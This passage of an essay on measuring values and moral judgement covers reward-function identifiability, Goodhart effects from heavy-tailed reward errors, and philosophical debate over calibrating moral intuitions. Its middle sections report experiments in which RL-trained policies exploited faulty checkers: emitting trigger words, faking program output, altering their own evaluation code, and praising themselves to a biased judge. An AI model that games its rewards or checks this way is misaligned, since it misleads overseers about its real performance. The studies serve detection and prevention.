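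A reward function R can represent a person's values by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner p represents how the person turns those values into behaviour, including every bias and weakness, so the person's behaviour is p(R). An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still has to work out both p and R from that behaviour.

Suppose someone orders dessert at every meal. She may value dessert and choose rationally. She may value her health more but give in when the menu arrives. She may value nothing and have a planner that produces the order regardless. Or she may hate dessert and always choose what she likes least. All four explanations predict that she will order dessert at every meal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

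Scientists also have unlimited strange theories that fit their data, and they usually dismiss them in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program describing the person who values nothing needs little more than the behaviour itself. The program for the person who gives in to temptation must be longer, because it also has to separate her values from her weaknesses. And any explanation can be reversed by adding only a few symbols, so that the person wants the opposite and plans perversely. A preference for simplicity therefore favours some absurd explanations over the sensible one, and hardly distinguishes the sensible one from its reverse.

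This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result holds for "reasonable" languages, but they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

The dispute about the moon was different because astronomers could collect evidence that one explanation predicted better than another. A slowing Earth should affect the apparent motion of the planets as well as the moon. Here, every candidate predicts all of the person's behaviour equally well, so watching her for longer never changes the relative probabilities a Bayesian observer assigns to the candidates. The theorem still applies if the observer asks her what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour. Evidence from inside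 her brain would go beyond behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which processes count as wanting dessert and which as making a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or planning that observation can't establish. People already make such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally. A developer might assume that a choice someone makes after a night's sleep reflects her values better than one she makes in a hurry. The developer could then treat her hurried choices as evidence about her errors. But no record of her choices could show that the assumption is true, so the developer would have to defend it on other grounds.

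## Errors that the learner can exploit

A systematic false positive is exploitable if a policy can learn to trigger it. If a checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and the policy writes that kind often enough for training to reinforce it, the policy may end up writing little else. By contrast, a telescope that makes red stars look brighter than they are has no effect on the stars themselves.

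### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, drew a similar distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the chapter "Progress and Entropy", he asks which of two devils a scientist is fighting. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which can be hard to understand but plays no tricks and doesn't change once someone has understood it. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, hides his methods and changes them when someone discovers them.

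Wiener thought that scientists face the Augustinian devil, meaning that nature does not change its behavior to defeat their methods. A physicist can therefore take as long as he likes over an experiment. His success depends on his best moments, while a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert opponent can exploit a single mistake. A checker that only measures is in the physicist's position, and its average error rate describes it fairly well. A checker that supplies a reward is closer to the chess player's position, because the learner can exploit its errors.

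Unlike Wiener's Manichaean devil, a policy in training can exploit a checker's weakness without wanting to win or knowing that the weakness exists, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Wiener describes this kind of process when he compares W. Ross Ashby's idea of a learning machine with natural selection, in which the patterns that last look purposeful although nobody gave them a purpose. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics this way, so some things in nature, unlike stars, adapt to what people do to them.

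### How selection magnifies error

Selection magnifies errors even without learning. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winning answer scores about 3.5 above the average.

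On average, half of that is error. The winner is really about 1.8 better than an average answer, and its score is also about 1.8 too high. The errors of all 100 answers average roughly zero, so a developer who calibrated the score on ordinary answers would find no bias. In general, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the share of the winner's score that is quality drops to a fifth. The winner then scores about 5.6, of which only 1.1 is quality.

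A second reading with a fresh error reveals the inflation, because the winner will score only about 1.8 on average. But if the checker always gives the same answer the same score, the second reading will match the first.

With normally distributed errors, the developer still gets a better answer by choosing the best-scoring one from a larger set, although quality rises less than the score does. If quality and error have equal variances, the best-scoring of 10 answers has a quality of about 1.1, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7.

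### Heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose an answer scores 10, and the score is the sum of its quality and an error. If both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the likeliest explanation is that each is 5, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5 together. But suppose the probability of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size. An error of 10 is then 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than an average quality, so the likeliest explanation is that the answer has about average quality and an error of nearly 10.

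Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs kept falls back to that of unselected ones. If the errors have a light enough tail, quality keeps rising as long as better outputs exist. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

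Developers usually use the KL divergence to penalize a policy for moving far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the frequency of errors above 10 from one in a thousand to one in ten, for a KL divergence of about 0.37. It could instead raise the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, for a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Either change raises the average reward by more than 1, and the second leaves 99.9% of the outputs as they were. For a similar gain in reward, the penalty is smaller when the errors are more extreme. The opposite is true of light-tailed errors, because extreme errors are so rare that producing them even occasionally is a large change from the original model.

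The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They also searched one of the models for strings with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced the highest-reward string they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues expected that future rewards might have heavier tails. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that error is independent of quality, which they doubted is true in practice.

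El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. In one of its examples with heavy-tailed errors, quality falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n outputs avoids the most severe failure for a broad class of rewards, because the reward can grow no faster than a power of log n.

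Even normally distributed errors can do harm if bad answers have more variable errors. Suppose good answers have a quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad answers have a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. To score over 6, a good answer needs an error more than five standard deviations above average, but a bad answer needs one only more than two above, so a bad answer is about 80,000 times as likely to score that high. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting answers by score can then be worse than choosing at random.

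Ordinary tests of reward models can miss errors that the learner can exploit. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 4 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution only 4% of the time. With 64 answers, it comes from the top 1% almost half the time. A fault confined to that top 1% hardly affects a reward model's average accuracy, but it can decide the result of a large search.

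Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in real answers from several language models, scored by several reward models. Failures were rare, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate experiment, one reward model failed on mathematics when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the model picked the best of 4 answers and was six percentage points lower when it picked the best of 256. No failure appeared when the model was also given the questions. But we can't tell from 256 answers what would happen with a thousand, and training can search much further than that.

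### An arithmetic checker with planted faults

A reward of 0 or 1 has no tail, since no answer can earn more than 1, but a policy can still learn to earn that 1 without being right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a checker to see when this happens. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could compute the true answer and record the policy's real accuracy alongside its reward. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems, on which Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2% before training.

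| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
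| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict when J is positive. The exception was OLMo when half of its correct answers were rejected. It was still more than 13 points behind at the end.

The "python" fault destroyed the policy's ability to do the task. The policy learned to replace its usual working with something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, since it couldn't run code. With "Certainly", it put the word first and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. But once every answer contained the word, they all earned the same reward, and the policy had nothing more to learn from. The 10% tolerance had the same effect, because by about step 50 the checker was accepting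 almost everything.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger. A negative value means answers with the trigger are worse than average. They measured this for many three-word phrases and trained OLMo with about 60 of them as triggers, one at a time. The table shows four of these triggers.

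| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases that correlated with bad answers caused collapse. Rarer ones mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them. Phrases that correlated with good answers spread along with those answers, and learning then stalled.

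The checker's initial error rate predicted little about how training turned out. When the researchers narrowed a tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training turned out worse. A checker that rejected every answer in English at first rejected nearly everything, yet both models recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language.

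The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. A fault that is disastrous for one policy can be harmless to another. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault involving that word had no effect on it.

### Unreliable triggers and trusted checks

Egashira and colleagues also made the faults unreliable. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, it badly delayed training but no longer caused complete collapse. When it worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was almost normal.

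The average rewards may explain why. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems honestly, honest work earns more than the trigger. At the start, however, the policy solved only about a fifth of them, so the trigger would have earned more than an average attempt. The trigger probably failed to spread because the policy learned arithmetic first. On problems that a policy hardly ever solves, it might learn to rely on even an unreliable trigger.

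Another experiment replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For faults that only stalled learning, using the perfect checker at one step in ten restored most of the lost progress. For the "python" fault, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while one step in two prevented it. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and so provided no learning signal, which meant that all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

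Policies also exploit faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, because the judge accepted it as an answer. In another study, a policy with write access to its own evaluation program learned to alter it in 99.9% of attempts, while its real success rate fell to 1.2%. When researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained with rewards from a model that grades reasoning steps, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

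### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a language-model judge. They scored answers against a rubric and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. They kept the two scores separate so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality. They tested four biases on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with Qwen3-4B.

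The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio from the first 60 steps to predict how soon it would do so. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For example, if a fifth of the successful answers contained it (odds of 0.25) and a third of the unsuccessful ones did (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5. The last column gives a detection system's estimate.

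| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Detector's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

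Features that good answers already tended to contain spread early, much as Egashira and colleagues' triggers with a positive conditional advantage did. Six runs of one small model are not much evidence for a general rule, but the timing matters for anyone monitoring a run. A developer who stopped watching at step 400 would have thought both self-praise biases were harmless. By the end, the policy trained with the self-praise bias on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias.

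The detection system is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training log, but isn't shown which part of a score was the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. It found the exploitation in all six runs that contained it, while a simpler monitor that judged 16 sampled steps separately missed three. A single polite answer gives no sign of exploitation, which shows only when thousands of answers have become polite in the same way. The comparison left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Those two could have served as blank runs, like the ones Chadwick used on Pettersson's assistants.

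### Leaky tests that did little harm

A false positive can be systematic without being exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about a hundred per task). The original tests accepted more wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

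The policy was already getting these undeserved rewards in the first few steps, and their share didn't grow. Untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. Each fault let through particular wrong programs for a particular task, so the policy had no trick it could carry over to other tasks. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling 16 programs for each before training and checking them against both sets of tests. The models were small and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so a stronger policy might still find a way to exploit such tests.

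### Scientists who select and subjects who react

Science has this problem more than the example of the star suggests, because journals that favour positive results are also selecting the best-scoring outputs. Besides replication, one remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and a method of analysis before the data exist. Zhang did this for the leaky tests, setting 1.5 points in advance as the largest difference that would count as negligible. Preregistration can stop an engineer from reporting only the most favourable of ten runs, but it doesn't change how the algorithm selects the policy's answers during training.

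People also react to being measured. Many patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, so doctors may send them home with a monitor that takes readings throughout the day. Developers do something similar when they score a policy with an instrument that was not used to train it, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges. The policy may still benefit from errors that the instrument shares with the checker.

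To find out how many people have cheated on their taxes, survey researchers can ask each person to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say "yes", about 20% have cheated, because the coin accounts for 50 points and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, so people have little reason to lie. Developers can't similarly keep a policy from reacting to its reward, because the reward is what makes the policy change.

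Inspectors and examiners rely on surprise, so they arrive unannounced or write new questions each year. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria, which limits how much a policy can gain from any one of them. Inspectors can also inspect less often if they impose a fine much larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose an undetected exploit earns 1 point, a trusted check catches one exploit in ten, and the policy loses 9 points each time it is caught. An exploit then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average. But a penalty that large also does much more harm to a policy that answered correctly when the trusted check wrongly flags it.

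Once a check affects the reward, the policy can also learn to exploit the check's errors. Developers therefore need to keep at least one check out of training, though even that check loses some of its value each time they use it. If they train many models and release the one that scores highest on it, they are also selecting for the check's errors, just as they would by picking the best-scoring of 100 answers.

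## Whether moral judgement can be calibrated

A trusted check needs someone who can find the right answer without relying on the instrument being tested. On moral questions, the instrument is usually a moral intuition, a judgement about a case that a person makes without consciously inferring it from a principle. Philosophers disagree about what could check these intuitions, and some doubt that intuitions measure anything.

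### The proton and the burning cat

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a container in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks that a proton has gone by. A passer-by sees youths set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Harman counted both thoughts as observations, meaning immediate judgements made without conscious reasoning. He also thought that both were theory-laden, since the first depends on some knowledge of physics and the second on some moral outlook.

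Harman objects to moral observation because moral facts seem unnecessary to explain it. We seem to need the proton to explain why the physicist thought of one, because it left the trail, but we seem to need only the burning cat and the passer-by's moral outlook to explain her thought. Given those, she would have had the same thought whether or not the act was wrong, so her judgement may be evidence about her rather than about the act. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015) points out that Harman wasn't a moral sceptic. He thought that moral properties could explain judgements if they were identical to certain descriptive properties, much as water is identical to H₂O.

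Nicholas Sturgeon, another American philosopher, replied by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. It was wrong because it was pointless cruelty, so for it not to be wrong, the youths would have had to do something else, such as pet the cat, the example in Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021). The passer-by would then not have thought it wrong, so her judgement does depend on the moral facts. Sturgeon's argument relies on supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way.

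Not everyone would pass this test. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a person who hates children and assumes that any fun they have must be wrong. He would reach the same verdict whatever the children did, so the wrongness of an act does not help explain his verdict. Whether someone's judgements vary with the moral facts is therefore usually an empirical question.

Harman could object that Sturgeon has assumed what he needed to prove, and that perhaps we should ask what the passer-by would have thought if the youths had burned the cat and this had not been wrong. Presumably she would still have condemned it. Sturgeon answers that the physicist faces the same problem. If her theory of particles is badly mistaken, something other than a proton left the trail, and she would still have thought it was a proton. He thinks it unfair to take physics for granted when assessing her observation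 but no moral beliefs when assessing the passer-by's. He admits that a false moral theory would lead to false observations, but says the same is true of a false scientific theory.

### How far the parity goes

Sturgeon is right about single observations. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. One of them could have argued that if a candle had not been releasing phlogiston, it would not have been burning, and he would not have thought it was releasing any. Similarly, people who think it wrong to write with the left hand could argue that if a boy had not been doing wrong, he would have been writing with his right hand, and they would not have scolded him. Anyone who applies a theory consistently can pass Sturgeon's test by the theory's own standards, even if the theory is false.

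Chemists had other ways to test the phlogiston theory. For example, they could weigh metals before and after burning, and the metals became heavier, although the theory held that they had lost phlogiston. Protons leave trails in cloud chambers, but they also curve in magnetic fields and trigger electronic detectors, so a physicist who distrusts cloud chambers can look for them in other ways. The parity between scientific observation and moral judgement therefore depends on whether wrongness also has effects beyond the judgements of people who already believe in it.

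Sturgeon and other Cornell realists think moral facts have many such effects. On their view, Hitler ordered the deaths of millions because he was depraved. Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to rescue settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, looked after his own comfort instead because he was "no damn good". Racial oppression caused unrest in South Africa under apartheid. Sturgeon even argues that the exceptional badness of North American slavery helps explain why widespread moral opposition to slavery arose when and where it did.

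Critics reply that other facts provide the explanation. Brian Leiter says that calling Hitler depraved restates what needs explaining. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, Charles thinks Alice is good because she kept her word, and once we know this, her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation. The Cornell realists have a good answer, which is that the same reasoning would eliminate pain and DNA, since the particles that make them up could be said to explain everything they explain.

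Cline therefore accepts that oppression causes unrest but questions whether this is a moral explanation. He draws on Pekka Väyrynen's view, which he admits is controversial, that words such as "oppressive" and "cruel" don't condemn anything by their meaning alone. Speakers convey condemnation with them because they share certain attitudes. If Väyrynen is right, what "oppressive" describes is enough to explain the unrest.

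We can reach a similar conclusion without any theory of language. Suppose two historians agree about how a government treated its people, but one thinks the treatment was wrong and the other thinks it was justified. Both can expect protests. In terms of Dorling's calculation about the moon, the protests are equally likely on either moral view, so observing them can't change the probability of either view. The behaviour of particles can count against a theory of protons, but the effects of oppression show only that it took place, not whether it was wrong.

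Evidence doesn't have to be explained by what it supports. Dark clouds at noon are evidence of rain at two o'clock, although the later rain doesn't explain the clouds. They count as evidence because people have often seen rain follow dark clouds. To trust moral intuitions on similar grounds, we would need a record of how often they had been right, and compiling that record would be a kind of calibration.

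### Cummins and the test key

Philosophers often rely on intuitions. In a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition*, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs. If the right act is the one that maximises well-being, it seems she should do it. Most people think this would be wrong, and many philosophers count this judgement as evidence against the theory that the right act maximises well-being.

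In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) agrees that moral philosophers who adjust theories and judgements to fit each other follow the form of ordinary scientific inference. Scientists also dismiss some data as noise, but they use what they know about the apparatus to do so. Cummins argues that nobody has comparable knowledge of intuition.

His example of how to obtain it is Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape, distance and colour and see how it distorted them. A similar test of intuition needs a key, a list of right answers to compare with people's judgements. As Irikefe (2024), in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets it out, Cummins places four conditions on the key:

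1. It must give access to what the intuitions are about, such as which acts are wrong.
2. It must not come from the intuitions being tested.
3. It must not come from any other source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
4. It must not consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because there would be no point in giving the test.

Cummins thinks that only a fully worked-out theory could meet these conditions, and only if philosophers accepted it for virtues such as simplicity and elegance rather than for its agreement with intuitions. But anyone with a complete theory of right and wrong could use it to work out what the surgeon should do, so Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

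That conclusion is slightly too strong. A parent feels a child's forehead even if there is a thermometer in the next room, and people often have to act before they can work out what a theory implies. A calibrated intuition would still be useful to them, but not as evidence for the theory, which is the use Cummins cares about.

"Maximise well-being" and "maximise suffering" are both simple rules. People reject maximising suffering because it is obviously monstrous, and that judgement is an intuition. Scientists use simplicity to choose among theories that already fit their observations, and in ethics the intuitions are the observations. A theory chosen without them might not resemble morality at all, so nobody may ever have a key that meets the second condition to check intuitions against.

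Cummins also suspects that intuitions come from tacit theories that are probably inaccurate. Philosophers can then dismiss an opponent's intuition as the product of a bad theory, and the opponent has no way to prove otherwise. Garwin and Weber were in a similar position until physicists tested gravitational-wave detectors with pulses of known energy. Moral intuitions can't be tested this way, because no one has a case whose wrongness is known independently of them.

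### Eyesight, telescopes and thermometers

Irikefe replies that Galileo's telescope didn't meet the conditions either. People knew the size and shape of the test objects by looking at them, and eyesight also needs calibrating, so the test violated the third condition. He also cites the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that Galileo could check his telescope against towers on Earth but not against craters on the moon, and that opponents such as Martin Horky argued it might work differently on the heavens.

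Irikefe also argues that the conditions would disqualify eyesight. An eye doctor tests a patient's vision by asking her to read letters from a chart, and he uses his own vision to check her answers. If another doctor has tested him, someone had to test that doctor, and eventually the chain reaches a person whose eyes nobody has tested. Since people learn about the world by looking, Irikefe concludes that the conditions must be too strict.

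The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the objection more general. If every source of evidence needs another source to certify it, the second needs a third, and so on without end. Then either nobody is justified in believing anything, or the demand for certification is mistaken. Either way, Cummins has not found a fault peculiar to intuition. The demand also seems to rest on an intuition about what justifies a belief.

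The history of the thermometer supports Irikefe's view of Cummins's third condition. People first judged thermometers by their sense of touch, which nobody had calibrated. If experimenters had insisted on meeting that condition, they could never have begun testing thermometers.

But the same history counts against another of Irikefe's arguments. The philosopher Brian Weatherson suggested that perception differs from intuition because it has separate kinds, such as sight and touch, that can check one another. Irikefe objects that touch needs calibrating too, so by Cummins's standard, checking sight by touch would be like calibrating a platinum thermometer with an uncalibrated mercury one. Yet Pouillet learned the freezing point of mercury in a similar way, using uncertified instruments that worked on different principles and still agreed. Weatherson's distinction therefore matters even though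 Cummins's third condition is wrong.

We have few independent instruments against which to check moral intuition. The encyclopedia entry rejects Cummins's argument but accepts that independent checks are unlikely to cover the full range of philosophical intuitions, because other sources of evidence are mostly about different things. For example, we don't use our eyes or ears to find out whether killing the visitor would be wrong.

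People can still test intuition against itself, as Regnault tested thermometers of one type against each other. He assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. The moral counterpart is supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If someone condemns an act when she hears about it before another case but excuses it when she hears about it after that case, at least one of her judgements is wrong, even if we cannot tell which. This test can expose an unreliable judge, but a person who consistently ignores the suffering of foreigners would pass it, just as air thermometers with the same wrong scale would pass Regnault's.

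Another supposed difference is that mistakes about the physical world have consequences. The philosopher Avner Baz says that people who misperceive things are liable to bump their heads against reality, whereas philosophers who misjudge an imaginary case can bump only against the philosophical consensus. Irikefe answers with a survey in which almost 700 American adults compared a photograph of Donald Trump's half-empty inauguration with one of Barack Obama's crowded one. Among Trump's voters, 15% said the Trump photograph showed more people, compared with 3% of people who hadn't voted. So people can misjudge what is in front of them, especially when loyalties are involved. But we know the 15% were wrong because anyone can compare the crowds. Baz's contrast requires only that such a comparison is possible, not that everyone accepts the result, and Irikefe doesn't offer a moral equivalent.

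### Extrapolating from easy cases

Cummins assumed that a key must cover everything the instrument will measure. Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, propose a less demanding method, which they call extrapolative calibration. It requires a certified subset, which is a limited group of cases in which the instrument is known to be right, and a theory of the instrument that explains why success on those cases should carry over to the rest. Physicists rely on both when they correct a metal measuring rod at a temperature they have never tried.

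This method avoids Cummins's dilemma because a partial key leaves questions for intuition to answer, and the certified cases may themselves come from intuition. However, Weinberg and colleagues think philosophers don't yet have a usable pair. They consider several kinds of intuition and find that each lacks one half of the pair.

Ordinary, easy intuitions, such as that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun, seem safe enough to certify as accurate. But no theory explains why people who get these right should also be right about the surgeon case. Forceful intuitions have the opposite problem. The theory that stronger intuitions are more likely to be true would apply to any case, but nobody has certified a set of forceful intuitions as accurate, and many people in Europe and the United States once felt strongly that homosexuality was impure. Weinberg and colleagues find the same gap for reflective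 intuitions and for those of experts. They don't conclude that calibration is impossible, and they urge philosophers not to give up on it.

Irikefe thinks that a usable certified subset and a usable theory of the instrument already exist. The subset consists of everyday judgements, such as that a particular action was kind or cruel. The theory is that people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use in daily life. Timothy Williamson thinks the main ability is imagining what would happen if things were different. Jennifer Nagel compares judging whether a character in a story knows something to seeing that a friend looks sad. Irikefe emphasises a skill, learned from other people, of recognising what the facts of a situation give them reason to do.

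Irikefe extends this trust only to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, even if they rarely do. Winning a lottery qualifies, since only a few balls need to fall differently, but a person splitting into two does not, because that would require different laws of biology. Within these limits, he compares people to ordinary chess players, who can understand a position they have never seen because the board and the pieces are the same. He leaves the final decision to experiments, and if the wording or order of the cases changes people's answers, he thinks philosophers should stop relying on those answers.

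### The same capacity in both settings

Irikefe has given a reason to trust moral judgements about realistic imaginary cases if everyday moral judgements are accurate, but he hasn't shown that the everyday ones are. People who use the same capacity in both settings will carry over its faults as easily as its merits. Gmelin's thermometer contained the same mercury in the Siberian winter as indoors, but he couldn't tell from this whether it was accurate in either place. Irikefe's theory is that people use the same capacity for both kinds of judgement, but he says little about how it works or where it would stop working.

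Irikefe cites a study in which Guy Kahane and colleagues asked people about dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save several others. They also asked how acceptable it was for, say, an underpaid executive to pad his expenses by $3,000 a year. People who were more willing to sacrifice the stranger were also more lenient about business ethics, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.31 on two measures. Irikefe uses this against Baz, as evidence that judgements about imaginary cases are connected with everyday ones. But correlations of that size account for only 6% to 10% of the variation, and they don't show whether the lenient or the strict were right. The lenient also scored higher on a measure of psychopathy, which might be a reason to distrust them, but only for someone who already thinks psychopathic traits distort moral judgement.

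Irikefe's experimental evidence has a similar limit. In one case, a man believes his wife is in hospital because a patient there has her name. The patient is someone else, but his wife has just had a heart attack and is in hospital. Researchers asked people in 23 countries whether he knows where she is, and about 70% to 90% agreed that he doesn't. Other studies failed to reproduce earlier reports that the order of cases changes people's answers. These results concern knowledge, not morality. They also address Regnault's question of whether people's readings are stable and agree with one another, rather than Cummins's question.

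The everyday cases would have to be certified in some other way, most obviously by agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* cites evidence that a few core values, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding harm to others, are found everywhere. It also says that people in all cultures agree about one of Peter Singer's examples, in which someone can save a toddler drowning in a shallow pond at the cost of a new suit. Such cases might serve as fixed points, as melting ice and steam do for thermometers.

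But the agreement could come from a common fault, since all humans share an evolutionary history. According to one well-known argument, natural selection shaped moral feelings to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the feelings were true. Irikefe appeals to evolution for the opposite purpose, arguing that our ancestors needed to judge reliably in unusual situations that could easily arise. This is convincing for eyesight but less so for morality. An animal that can't see a cliff may fall off it, but an ancestor who cared only about his own tribe might have had more descendants than one who cared about everyone.

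The evolutionary argument isn't decisive either. It assumes that what helped our ancestors live together has nothing to do with what is right, but someone who thinks morality is largely about living together would expect the two to overlap. To find out how far they overlap, we would need to know what is right independently of the feelings evolution gave us, and Cummins said we lack that access.

Part of an everyday moral judgement can be calibrated, however. A woman who thinks her teasing is harmless may learn from her friends that it humiliates them. If this keeps happening, she can conclude that she underestimates how much teasing hurts and allow for it in future, as a physicist corrects for a thermometer that reads too low. Her judgements about which jokes are cruel will improve. But she can't learn from her friends' reports whether it is wrong to humiliate people for fun, and if she didn't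 already think it was, she would have no reason to treat the correction as a moral one.

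## Whether moral disagreement can be traced to error and corrected

If two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, and a physicist can look for the fault. A disagreement between two people about whether an act is wrong may not involve a mistake, and if it does, it is less clear how anyone would find it. Researchers can begin with the easier question of whether one person's verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed.

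### Verdicts that depend on the order of cases

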